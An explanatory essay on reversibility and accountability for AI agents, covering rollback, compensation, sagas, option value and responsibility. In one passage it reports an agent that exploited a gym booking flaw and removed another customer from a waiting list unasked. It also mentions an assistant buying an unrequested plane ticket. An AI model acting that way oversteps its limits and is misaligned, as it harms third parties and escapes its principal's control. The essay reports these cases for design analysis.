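# Reversibility and accountability as design constraints for autonomous systems

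## What do reversibility and accountability mean for a machine's actions?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Examples include driverless cars, trading programs and some weapons. An AI agent is an autonomous system built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. It acts through software tools such as an email account, a database or a payment service. Whoever designs, buys or regulates an autonomous system must decide which actions it may take on its own. One proposal is to base that decision on reversibility, roughly whether someone can undo the action, and on accountability, roughly whether some party must explain the action to others and face consequences for it.

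Suppose an AI agent working for the purchasing manager of a small furniture maker makes three mistakes in one morning. First, it rewrites a column of figures in the manager's private budget spreadsheet. Then it orders two tonnes of oak. Finally, it emails a confidential drawing, which belongs to a hotel the company is fitting out, to an outsider called Martin, whose address is listed next to that of a colleague with the same name.

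The spreadsheet is easy to fix. The program keeps earlier versions and nobody else has opened the file, so the manager goes back to the copy from just before nine. This is a rollback, which returns a system to a saved earlier state. Here it also achieves restoration, meaning that the affected state is again what it was before the action. A rollback does not always achieve restoration. If the company rolled its mail server back to 9:59, the email would disappear from the company's records but remain in Martin's inbox.

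Undoing the oak purchase takes more work. The supplier agrees to collect the oak and refund the price, less a 5 per cent charge. By the time this is done, a lorry has made two trips, another customer may have waited for timber, and the accounts show two payments instead of none. A refund is a form of compensation, which is a further action that makes up for an earlier one without restoring the exact earlier state.

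Neither remedy works well for the email. Once Martin has read the drawing, no later message can remove it from his memory, and he may have forwarded it. The company could pay the hotel for the leak, but at ten o'clock nobody can say how large the bill will be (it depends partly on whether Martin works for a rival hotel), and the hotel has never agreed to trade its secrets for money. The definition therefore includes limits. An action is reversible if someone with the authority and the means can undo its effects, or can compensate for them at an accepted and bounded cost. By this definition, the edit is reversible, the order is reversible if the company can accept the 5 per cent, and the email is irreversible.

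Published guidance differs slightly on which actions count as reversible. The first version of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments as examples of irreversible actions. But a refund can often make up for a payment, so many payments are irreversible only if compensation doesn't count as reversal. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) avoids this problem by grading actions by how hard they are to undo. Changes to drafts, pending records and editable fields are easy to undo, while payments, final submissions and changes to authoritative records are hard. For example, if an agent files a completed form, reversing that takes a formal cancellation or an appeal.

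### The same action can be reversible or not

Whether an action is reversible depends on the circumstances, including who is allowed to undo it, so nobody can classify actions by name alone. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes how, in August 2026, an Australian called Andrew asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform running on Anthropic's Claude model, to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes months earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which Andrew had not asked it to do. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's cyber security agency, noted that the agent could not reverse the removal. The gym controls the list and presumably could have put the name back, so the removal was irreversible for the agent but perhaps quite easy for the gym to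 reverse, at least until the class filled up.

Whether an action can be reversed depends just as much on time. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a user outside Japan who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices only when it is too late for a refund. The same purchase may have been reversible an hour after it was made.

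An action can also become hard to reverse once other people rely on it. The current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* warns that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers further obligations, as a contract or a sale does. It contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can reschedule them, with one that emails outsiders. Even the furniture maker's spreadsheet could have caused this problem. If the finance director had opened it at ten past nine and quoted the wrong total to the bank, restoring the old file would not have corrected the bank's number.

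Whether an action can be reversed does not depend on who authorised it. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a matter of what the tool does and what a rollback requires in practice, separate from whether a human must approve. Many systems have an approval gate, where the system must stop until a person permits the next action. If the purchasing manager had clicked "approve" at such a gate at ten o'clock, Martin would still have read the drawing. A gate may prevent a bad action, and it changes who decided on it, but it doesn't let anyone undo the action.

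### Five things that "responsible" can mean

Accountability raises a different difficulty, because the everyday word "responsible" covers several relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) names accountability, liability, blameworthiness, role-responsibility and causality as notions that overlap with moral responsibility. When a sole trader attaches the wrong file by hand, all of them tend to fall on one person, so using a single word causes little confusion, but in the case of the hotel's drawing they fall on more than one party.

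In the least demanding sense, being responsible for something means helping to cause it. The agent helped cause the leak by picking the address, as did the manager who set the task and whoever stored the two Martins' addresses side by side. A machine can clearly be responsible in this sense, just as a frozen pipe can be responsible for a flood.

Moral responsibility, which means being a fitting target of praise or blame for an action or outcome, requires more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts require at least three things of the person: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom in choosing how to act. If the company's IT administrator had switched off the warning for messages to outside addresses on Friday because colleagues found it annoying, knowing what it was for, the administrator would be a much better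 target for blame than the manager, who had no way of knowing it was off. If everyone had taken reasonable care, there might be a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which blame seems fitting although no one meets the conditions for it.

Accountability is a relation in which a party must explain an action to others and face consequences for it. The hotel will probably ring the company's director, not the IT administrator, to ask how its drawing got out, even though the director was on a train at ten o'clock and touched nothing. The director owes the hotel an explanation, and if the explanation is poor, the hotel can take its business elsewhere.

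Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair a harm, and it can exist without blame. If the contract says that the furniture maker pays for any leak of the hotel's documents, the company is liable even if none of its employees did anything wrong.

Accountability can also look forward, as a duty to prevent harm. The firm that sold the agent may have promised to keep its address matching reliable. If so, it had that duty before ten o'clock and still has it, whether or not anyone blames it for this email.

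Of the five, accountability is the one the design rule depends on. In *Accountability in Computer Systems*, Kroll (2020) explains that it requires someone to answer to someone else for something, and that whoever receives the answer must be able to impose consequences. Without records of how people built a system and how it behaved, there is little to answer with. Kroll borrows from research on public administration a list of eight kinds of accountability, including legal, political, managerial, professional and market accountability. The director's call with the hotel is an example of market accountability. A summons from a data protection regulator would be an example of legal accountability, with a different audience and different penalties. *No One to Blame* (2026) adopts a similar definition from Maranke Wieringa, in which people such as developers and users explain and justify a system's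 design, use, decisions and outcomes to a forum, such as a regulator.

In both versions of the rule, people and organisations answer for the machine's actions. Cranefield (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, points out that most work treats AI as an object of accountability, something whose behaviour others must track, justify or constrain, and asks what it would take for software to participate in accountability.

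### A name in a log

Before the hotel can question anyone, it has to know which system acted and on whose behalf. Establishing this is called attribution. The person or organisation on whose behalf a system acts is its principal, here the furniture maker. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with a national identity scheme for AI agents in China, breaks attribution into two links that outsiders must be able to check independently: from the action to the agent, and from the agent to the principal. If either link is missing, the hotel has no one to question about the leaked drawing. An insurance fund might still compensate the hotel, but it would get no explanation and no one would face any consequence.

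In practice even the first link can be hard to establish. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five allied cyber agencies, describes several agents that jointly approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. One agent plans, another retrieves information, and a third executes. Because each agent has a narrow task and the logs are fragmented, investigators struggle to say which component or design choice caused the error.

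Even perfect logs would not ensure accountability, most directly because they may name the wrong party. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes a straw principal, a real legal person recorded as the agent's principal who is not the party actually responsible. If the straw principal is a shell company with one director, no assets and an address abroad, the hotel can do nothing with the log, even though it is accurate. The same holds if the named company has closed, or if the named person never had access to the information that would explain the action. Naming a party can hurt its reputation, which may deter the next careless operator, but it does not repair the harm already done.

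Kroll's account of the Ariane 5 rocket also shows that finding the exact cause of a failure may not identify a person responsible for it. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself shortly after its launch in June 1996, at a direct cost of about $370 million. Investigators traced the failure to a subroutine that tried to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit format and served no purpose after lift-off. Yet the inquiry spread responsibility over several functions in the programme, and no individual or part of the development team bore it directly. Kroll does not consider this simply a failure of accountability, because the European Space Agency was certainly responsible as an organisation, and the blame that fell on the whole development effort changed engineering practice. The agency already existed as a body that others could question, and an agent's log cannot create such a body where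 none exists.

Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each running agent a unique identifier that links it to its user. They are suitably cautious about the result, saying only that reliable attribution *could* make reliable accountability possible.

### The rule in two forms

The design rule that joins the two safeguards is a reconstruction from several proposals with different emphases. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the oldest, a page from a 1979 internal IBM training course. According to the page, a computer must never make a management decision because it can never be held accountable. The page makes no exception for decisions that are easy to undo. Its origin is unclear. Someone found it among their father's work papers, a flood later destroyed it, and IBM's archives could not locate a copy.

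Shavit and colleagues recommend that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. They also want at least one "human entity", meaning a person, a corporation or another legal body, to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. This excludes harms that someone has already made good. Together, the two recommendations suggest that one safeguard may substitute for the other, but the white paper never states this, and it presents its practices as layers to use together.

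Government guidance more often calls for both reversibility and accountability. ASD and its partners call explicit accountability an essential prerequisite and tell organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency gains. In a July notice, ASD (2026) asks for agent actions that people can review, audit and, where necessary, reverse. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, a standard for Australian government bodies, says people should be able to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions and agencies should document who is accountable for autonomous decisions.

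The weaker rule, "reversible or accountable", lets a system act alone if the action is reversible or if some party will have to answer for it. The stronger rule, "reversible and accountable", requires both. The rules differ only when an action meets exactly one of the two conditions, which is enough under the weaker rule but not the stronger. If the rule in force doesn't permit an action, the system must stop at an approval gate or leave the action to a person.

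| Action | "Reversible or accountable" | "Reversible and accountable" |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to a private file, with a company that answers for it | May act alone | May act alone |
| The same edit by an agent that no one can trace | May act alone | Must stop |
| Confidential email to an outsider, with a company that answers for it | May act alone | Must stop |
| The same email by an agent that no one can trace | Must stop | Must stop |

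The order for oak can go in different rows depending on the circumstances. It passes both forms if there is a named buyer and a right to cancel until five o'clock, but only the weaker form if the supplier starts cutting the timber to size at once.

An agent built to the weaker form could therefore have sent the hotel's drawing without asking anyone, as long as the furniture maker accepted responsibility for it. Once the company accepted responsibility for everything the agent did, the weaker rule would never stop the agent again, even when an action could not be undone. The meaning of "accountable" is important because, if a name in a log is enough, the agent could take any action with a shell company listed as the accountable party.

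An agent built to the stronger form could tidy files that have saved versions and place orders that the company can still cancel, as long as it ran under the name of a principal whom others can question. It would write the email to Martin but leave it in the drafts folder. It would do the same with nearly every other message to an outsider, including hundreds of harmless ones, and someone at the furniture maker would have to read them.

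## Why would anyone require one or the other?

Someone has to read those hundreds of emails, and backups and cancellation rights cost money, so a company needs a reason to require either safeguard. The arguments for reversibility come largely from older debates about cars, power stations and forests, in which people had to decide before they knew the consequences.

### Deciding before anyone knows the consequences

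David Collingridge described what he called the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 the car's design was still easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the trouble with air pollution or leaded petrol. Today the harms are easy to see, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them as well.

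Most attempts to escape the dilemma aim at better prediction, and Collingridge thought they would fail. A gambler who bets on a die knows every possible result and its probability, but the developer of a new technology often can't list the possible results, so can't calculate an expected gain. Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. If a corrigible decision turns out to be a mistake, people discover this quickly and cheaply, and the damage is small and easy to repair. Discovery is part of the definition, so a backup doesn't make a decision corrigible if nobody notices the mistake until the backup has expired.

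According to Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge advised choosing options with low fixed costs, and many small units over a few large ones, when nobody knows what a correction will cost. His case studies of inflexible technology included nuclear power and the US space shuttle, which both had long lead times and specialised infrastructure.

Collingridge was writing about whole technologies, but his argument also applies to an agent's individual actions whenever the person who assigns the task cannot list the ways it might go wrong. Andrew, whose agent removed another customer from a gym's waiting list, had probably never thought to forbid that.

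Croy's main objection is that making a technology easy to correct costs money, as Collingridge accepted, and that nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how frequent and how severe the mistakes will be. Collingridge had ruled out that kind of prediction. The money is wasted if the mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial. A less flexible approach may also be more reasonable when a problem is urgent. Croy argues that in complete ignorance there is no reason to prefer a corrigible path to any other, and concludes only that developers should include some corrigible options among those they pursue.

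Croy is right that someone has to estimate the mistakes before spending much on correcting them. This is less of a problem for a company whose agent places 200 similar orders a month, because it can soon count how many go wrong, though it can't learn this way how often an unprecedented disaster will happen. The claim about complete ignorance goes too far when two ways of doing a job differ mainly in reversibility. For example, archiving old emails clears an inbox as well as deleting them does and lets the user change their mind, so it is preferable even without a forecast of mistakes.

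### What is the chance to change course worth?

Economists reached a similar conclusion without assuming ignorance. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, showed why delaying an irreversible decision can be worthwhile. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a piece of land that its owner can develop or preserve in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and the owner doesn't learn which use will be worth more in the second period until that period begins. The owner can then choose the better use only if the land was preserved in the first period.

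The option value is what the owner gains, on average, by choosing after learning instead of before:

option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

E means the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and "develop" and "preserve" stand for what each use is worth in the second period. The option value is never negative, because an owner who learns something can ignore it and do what they would have done without it. It doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk, but it does depend on the owner learning something. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

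The same reasoning applies to an agent's purchase. Suppose the furniture maker's agent can buy a discounted pallet of oak. The oak is sound with probability 0.6, in which case the company gains £100. Otherwise it is warped and the company loses £120. The agent can buy at once with no right of return. It can wait a day for an inspection, which costs £10 in all and shows for certain whether the oak is sound. Or it can buy from a supplier that accepts returns within a week, which cuts the loss on a warped pallet to £20.

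| What the agent does | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Buys now, no returns | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 | £12 |
| Waits for the inspection, buys only sound oak | 0.6 × 100 − 10 | £50 |
| Buys now, returns warped oak | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 | £52 |

Choosing after the inspection brings in £60 on average, and the best choice without it brings in £12, so the option value is £48. Waiting costs £10, which leaves £38. The right of return is worth slightly more, because the company gets the oak at once and pays to return it only if it is bad.

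However, the £52 is correct only if someone always notices warped oak within the week. Let *d* be the probability that they do. The average result is then 12 + 40*d*, which is more than £50 only if *d* is above 0.95. A company that catches nine warped pallets out of ten would make £48 on average and would do better to wait for the inspection.

That threshold is so high because waiting is cheap in this example. If the delay cost £30, waiting would be worth only £30, and buying with a right of return would be better whenever *d* was above 0.45. Reversibility is therefore most useful where delay is expensive and mistakes show up quickly. The example also partly answers Croy's question about how much correction to buy. Even if the company notices every warped board, it should pay at most £2 a pallet for the right of return when an inspection is available for £10, but it could pay up to £40 when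 there is no inspection.

Waiting can have irreversible effects of its own. In the OECD's example of climate policy, a government that postpones action avoids spending money it can't get back, but the planet may warm irreversibly in the meantime.

There is little evidence on how large option values are in practice. The OECD describes a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica in which the option value was positive but mattered much less than more ordinary questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, respondents implicitly valued a year's chance to learn more at over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement, though the sample was only 158 people. The theory can show that keeping an option open has some value, but a company still has to measure that value to know whether it covers the cost.

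### The maxim about computers and management

The best-known argument for accountability is a page from a 1979 IBM training course, which bars computers from management decisions on the grounds that nobody can hold a computer accountable. Willison believes that the image first appeared online in February 2017, in a tweet by @bumblebike. The page is missing from IBM's archives but may still be authentic, since branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The blog post *Don't let machines make decisions* credits the words to an IBM manager's presentation but gives no source. The evidence for the page is therefore one image and its owner's account of it, and nothing indicates that the rule was ever company policy.

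The argument on the page also assumes, without saying so, that whoever makes a decision must answer for it, but organisations separate these roles all the time. The furniture maker's director, for example, had to explain the leaked drawing to the hotel without having decided to send it.

In OpenAI's 2023 white paper on governing agents, Shavit and colleagues also separate deciding from being accountable. An AI system may decide, as long as a human entity, and not the system alone, is accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. The philosopher Christian List has suggested a related condition for high-stakes uses, that the machine must function as a moral agent or someone else must take on its liability. Shavit and colleagues say they require accountability so that somebody has an incentive to make harms rarer and less severe. But people also want accountability in order to compensate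 victims, get an explanation and express blame, and an arrangement that achieves one of these aims can fail at the others.

### Four purposes of accountability

Accountability can deter carelessness, as the pallet of oak shows. Suppose the company builds the warped oak into a customer's staircase and the customer bears the £120 loss. If the company never has to pay for the loss, buying at once is worth £60 to it and waiting for the inspection is worth only £50. It will buy at once, even though the company and the customer together would be £38 better off if it waited. If the company always has to pay, buying at once is worth only £12, so it will wait. If it has to pay with probability *q*, buying at once is worth 60 − 48*q*, so it will wait whenever *q* is above about 0.21. Accountability can therefore deter carelessness even if most victims never collect, but not if the company almost always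 avoids paying.

Shavit and colleagues apply the same idea to cases that are harder to prevent. If no one can stop a criminal from using an agent to run a scam, a good chance of being traced may still deter the criminal. They also suggest deciding in advance how much responsibility developers, deployers and users will bear for harm an agent causes after they lose control of it, which would encourage them to build better controls.

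Deterrence works only on people who could have acted differently, and there may be several. In the white paper's example of the plane ticket to Japan, the developer could have built a more reliable model, the company offering the assistant could have required approval, the user could have kept control of purchases, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each can blame the others, and the one who ends up paying may not reasonably have been able to prevent the mistake. Shavit and colleagues therefore want society to agree on baseline practices for each party, so that after a harm people can ask who failed to follow them. Responsibility would vary with the setting. A doctor who uses an agent to make diagnoses in a hospital may bear more of it, but if a company sells the same tool to consumers, more may fall on the company.

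Compensating victims is a separate purpose, and it doesn't require identifying a careless party, because an insurer or a public fund can pay. This is a problem for the white paper's proposal, which covers only *uncompensated* harms. If a public fund had paid for the customer's staircase, the proposal would not require anyone to answer for it, and the furniture maker would have no more reason to inspect its oak than before. The white paper mentions other scholars' more radical idea of making agents legal persons and requiring them to carry insurance. That would also pay victims, but it would deter carelessness only if the premiums rose with the risk and fell on someone who could reduce it. The proposal is also limited to "direct" harms. The white paper treats job losses, and failures that affect many similar agents at once, as indirect impacts that may need other remedies.

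Even a victim who has been fully compensated may want an explanation, and so may other users of the product. *Don't let machines make decisions* suggests that a computer could explain its decisions better than any human. Shavit and colleagues warn that an agent asked to justify its actions afterward is likely to invent its reasons. If they are right, a useful explanation has to come from records made at the time and people who can interpret them.

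The last purpose is to express blame. *Don't let machines make decisions* argues that "accountable" means "punishable": a manager who decides badly can lose a bonus or a job, but a computer has nothing comparable to lose. The post questions blame even among humans, citing the 15 million appointments that patients of the British health service miss each year. A fine would punish a single parent who couldn't find childcare but wouldn't solve the childcare problem. People who expect punishment also have a reason to hide what went wrong, so looking for someone to blame can make an explanation harder to get.

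### OpenAI's rules for its own models

OpenAI's white paper was addressed to people, whereas the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. The model should minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and this rule has the highest level of authority, which neither users nor developers can override. When several approaches would work, the model should favour one that is easy to reverse, preferably one it can reverse itself without further work by the user. Before an irreversible step, it should consider precautions such as making a backup, doing a trial run, or writing down what it did and how to reverse it.

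The document doesn't forbid irreversible actions, but it asks the model and the user to agree on a scope that sets out what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable and when the model must stop and ask. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a standard form, with entries such as a maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce and audit it. Every scope must also have a time limit, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. OpenAI doesn't want the model to ask about every trivial step, because users might start to approve everything out of habit.

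In one of the document's examples, a user asks the model to delete six months of promotional emails and unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read. The approved response is to offer to archive the emails instead of deleting them right away, and to show the user a list of newsletters before cancelling any.

OpenAI updated the document on 29 October 2026. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), says the new text organises the rules around five values, including harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with an earlier version and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

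A duty to consider foreseeable consequences would not, by itself, deal with the ignorance that worried Collingridge. A preference for reversible steps helps even with consequences that nobody foresaw. If one of the archived promotional emails turns out to contain the only copy of a travel voucher, the user can still find it.

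## How is an action by an autonomous system undone?

An archived email is easy to get back because the mail program never deleted it. Other ways of undoing a computer's action also require someone to arrange beforehand to keep whatever the repair will need. Database engineers developed most of these methods decades before anyone built an AI agent, mainly to cope with crashes and typing errors.

### Logs and transactions

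The most direct method is to record the old state before changing it. Copying a whole database before every edit would be too slow, so the software usually keeps a log, a running list of changes. Jim Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981) describes a log in which each record gives the object that changed, its old value and its new value. To undo a series of changes, the software works backwards through the log and restores each old value. If a disk fails and only the previous night's copy remains, the software can load that copy and use the new values to reapply the day's changes.

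Restoring an old value can erase a change someone else has made since. Suppose the furniture maker has 100 boards in stock. Its agent wrongly deducts 10, leaving 90, and a colleague then sells 5, leaving 85. If the software restores the old value of 100, the record will omit the sale. Gray's answer is to log the change, "minus 10", instead of the old and new values. Undoing the mistake then means adding 10, which gives the correct 95. This works for sums, but Gray admitted that nobody knew how far the method would extend. If an agent rewrites a paragraph and a colleague then edits it, the rewrite has no equally simple opposite.

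Some changes must also take effect together. If an agent moves £500 between two accounts and the power fails halfway, the money has left the first account without reaching the second. A transaction prevents this by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The database makes the changes provisionally, then either commits them, which makes them permanent, or aborts the transaction and uses the log to undo them.

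Until a transaction commits, the database normally hides its changes from other transactions. Otherwise a second transaction might act on a provisional figure, and undoing the first would mean undoing the second too, and perhaps a third that relied on the second. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, call this chain of reversals "cascading aborts".

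Gray divided actions into three kinds, according to what an abort requires. The software need not undo unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file. It can and must undo protected actions, such as an ordinary database update. Nothing can undo a real action, such as a cash dispenser paying out banknotes. Gray illustrates the difference with Theseus, who used a string as a log to retrace his path out of the Labyrinth but could not undo killing the Minotaur.

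### Waiting before acting

Because no log can bring back banknotes, Gray's software postpones real actions until the transaction commits. The cash machine first records the withdrawal and only then pays out. (Engineers call the question of when to release such an action the output commit problem.)

An operator can also hold an action for a fixed period. Email programs with an "undo send" button hold each message for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it. If the furniture maker's mail server had held outgoing messages for ten minutes, the manager could have stopped the hotel's drawing before it reached Martin. But the delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and it also slows down every harmless message.

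### Checkpoints and replay

In a long task, starting over can be more wasteful than the original mistake, so a program can save checkpoints, which are copies of its state that it can return to. To reach a moment between two checkpoints, the software loads the earlier one and replays the log from there. The replay has to reuse the recorded result of each step, because carrying out the steps again would send the furniture maker another two tonnes of oak.

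### A saga for a business trip

Transactions suit jobs that take a second or two, but not jobs like Gray's example of booking a trip, which involves several companies and may take days. The airline will not lock its seats while a traveller looks for a hotel, and a travel agent can't abort a booking that the airline has already committed. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of short transactions. Either all of them succeed, or the system runs compensating transactions to amend the part that went through.

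Suppose an agent arranges a trip for the furniture maker's manager. It books a flight for £220, with a £45 cancellation fee, and a hotel for £160, with a £20 fee. Then it tries to book a car, but the hire company has none left.

| Step | Outcome | Total paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Book flight | Succeeds | £220 |
| 2. Book hotel | Succeeds | £380 |
| 3. Book car | Fails | £380 |
| 4. Cancel hotel | £140 refund | £240 |
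| 5. Cancel flight | £175 refund | £65 |

The agent doesn't need to cancel the car because that step changed nothing. It cancels the rest in reverse order because later steps may rely on earlier ones. For example, the hotel might have given a discount valid only with the flight. After the cancellations, the company has no trip and has lost £65.

Cancelling a step may balance the accounts again but leave its other effects in place. Korth and colleagues give the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. Because of the sale, the shop may already have placed an order with its supplier and added the customer to a mailing list, and it has to decide separately whether to reverse each of those.

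The agent could have lost less by booking in a different order. If cars are free to cancel, it should book the car first, then the hotel, then the flight. If each booking fails independently one time in 20, the agent loses an average of about £5 a trip in cancellation fees with the original order and about 90p with the new one. The agent also doesn't have to cancel everything when a booking fails. If a taxi from the airport costs £50, taking one is cheaper than cancelling the other bookings, and the manager still gets to the meeting.

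### When the compensation fails

The hotel's website might be down when the agent tries to cancel. Korth and colleagues hold that compensation must finish once it has begun, so the usual remedy is to retry. Red Hat's documentation on sagas recommends retrying up to a limit and then handing the problem to people. Gray's last resort is a message to a human: "Help, I can't handle this". Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* also calls for an alert with as much information as possible about the failure.

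Repeating a cancellation is safe only if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Cancel booking 4471" is safe to repeat, but "refund £140" might pay out twice. If the hotel cancellation fails, the company has a room it doesn't want until someone resolves the problem. An agent that undoes steps in strict reverse order can't cancel the flight until then either, and the flight's cancellation fee may rise in the meantime. It would be better to cancel the flight at once, unless the hotel cancellation depends on the flight booking.

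Slow replies cause a different problem. If the car company takes too long to answer, the agent may assume the booking failed and cancel the trip, a minute before the company confirms the car. arc42, a guide to software quality, lists a similar case in which a charge goes through after its refund. Red Hat warns that a cancellation can arrive before the order it is meant to cancel, and so have no effect. The car company could handle this by storing the early cancellation and rejecting the matching order when it arrives.

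### Undo for AI agents

Early work on AI agents largely reused these methods. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built software that carries out a language model's actions and lets the user check the results afterwards. They expected this to be easier in many cases than checking the model's code beforehand. For databases, GoEX offers two kinds of undo. It can hold a transaction open until the user accepts the result, which guarantees a clean reversal but can make other users wait. Or it can commit the transaction immediately and rely on the model to write a second command that reverses the first. This avoids the wait, but the undo works only if the model writes that command correctly.

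GoEX can test a reversing command in an isolated environment before using it. Because copying a large database takes a lot of computing resources, the model writes a small imitation of the database for the test. The same model writes the action, the reversal and the imitation, so a single misunderstanding could affect all three. For online services, GoEX keeps a table of which reversals have worked, aiming for the model to be "wrong at most once". One mistake per service may be tolerable for chat messages but not for payments. Developers who need guarantees can fill in the table themselves. For email, which no one can reliably unsend, GoEX relies on permissions instead, such as letting an agent read messages but not send them. Patil and colleagues describe the design but don't measure how often its reversals succeed.

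*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied sagas to groups of agents. The software pairs each booking with a cancellation, as in the business trip, and records which bookings depend on which, so it can determine what to cancel after a failure. It then replans only the affected part of the trip.

In March 2025, Chang and Geng compared SagaLLM with four language models on four planning problems. In one, friends are gathering for a wedding when an accident triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver called Pat leave for the airport at about one o'clock, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. This error is good evidence that an agent needs a record of its past actions outside the model, but the test is weak evidence about undoing those actions because it compared schedules on paper and nobody cancelled a real booking. Chang and Geng write that only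 SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also call the plan from OpenAI's o1 model feasible, and that plan got everyone there in time for the photographs.

### The agent's context and the world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates an agent's context from the world the agent has changed. The context is the text the model works from, including its instructions and the results of earlier steps. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but how much of the world can be restored depends on what the agent did.

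Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes. Reading a file changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo. Creating a file can be undone exactly by deleting it. Booking a ticket cannot be undone exactly, but cancelling it for a fee can compensate. Settling a payment or deleting the only copy of some data is irreversible. They count sending an email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. That is reasonable if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but not if it leaked a confidential drawing.

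They conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". A more capable model still can't unsend an email, so the only ways to make changing course easier are to change the tools, for instance by adding a cancellation function to a booking service, or to leave irreversible steps until later. Their experiment is more informative than their proof, which follows almost directly from how they define the four classes.

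In the experiment, a user changes the instructions partway through a task. The proposed method, the Revision Absorber, looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. It goes back to just before that action, undoing or compensating for what it can, and continues from there. Zhai and colleagues compared it with four alternatives on three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as arranging travel. They ran each method 144 times with the model DeepSeek-V3, and a language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

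| Method | Quality | Steps discarded per run | Text processed (thousand tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know about the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77.1 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116.6 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136.8 |
| Accept the change but undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 137.0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 110.0 |

The Absorber discarded 14.6 times fewer steps than a full restart, and the difference in quality between them was small enough to be due to chance. It used more computing, processing about 17 per cent more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. But it made only 0.78 reversals per run, against 3.44 for a full restart, which would be valuable if each reversal meant a cancellation fee.

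The benefit also depended on the kind of change. When the user only added a requirement, undoing nothing did just as well as the Absorber (3.63 against 3.60). When the user added a restriction, the Absorber scored 2.72 and undoing nothing scored 1.92. In the one run the paper describes in detail, the conflicting action was the last of nine, which is the easiest case for a partial rollback because the other eight can stay. The tools were simulated, so the experiment can't show how often a real hotel would refuse a refund.

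### Going back with a better plan

More recent systems use rollback to help agents finish long tasks. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and working files together each time the model makes a decision. The two have to match, or the agent might look for a file that the rollback has removed. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses a checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the note to the context. The system takes the results of earlier steps from the log, so it doesn't repeat requests to outside services, but it can't undo those requests either.

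Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. With GPT-5.4, an agent that carried on after each failed check completed 62.2 per cent of the tasks. AgentRewind did better, and it also beat restarting from scratch with notes and having a separate safety model vet each action. However, after every attempt the benchmark showed the agent the first requirement it had failed. An agent in an office would often have to find its own mistakes, and a checkpoint doesn't help if the agent hasn't noticed that anything is wrong.

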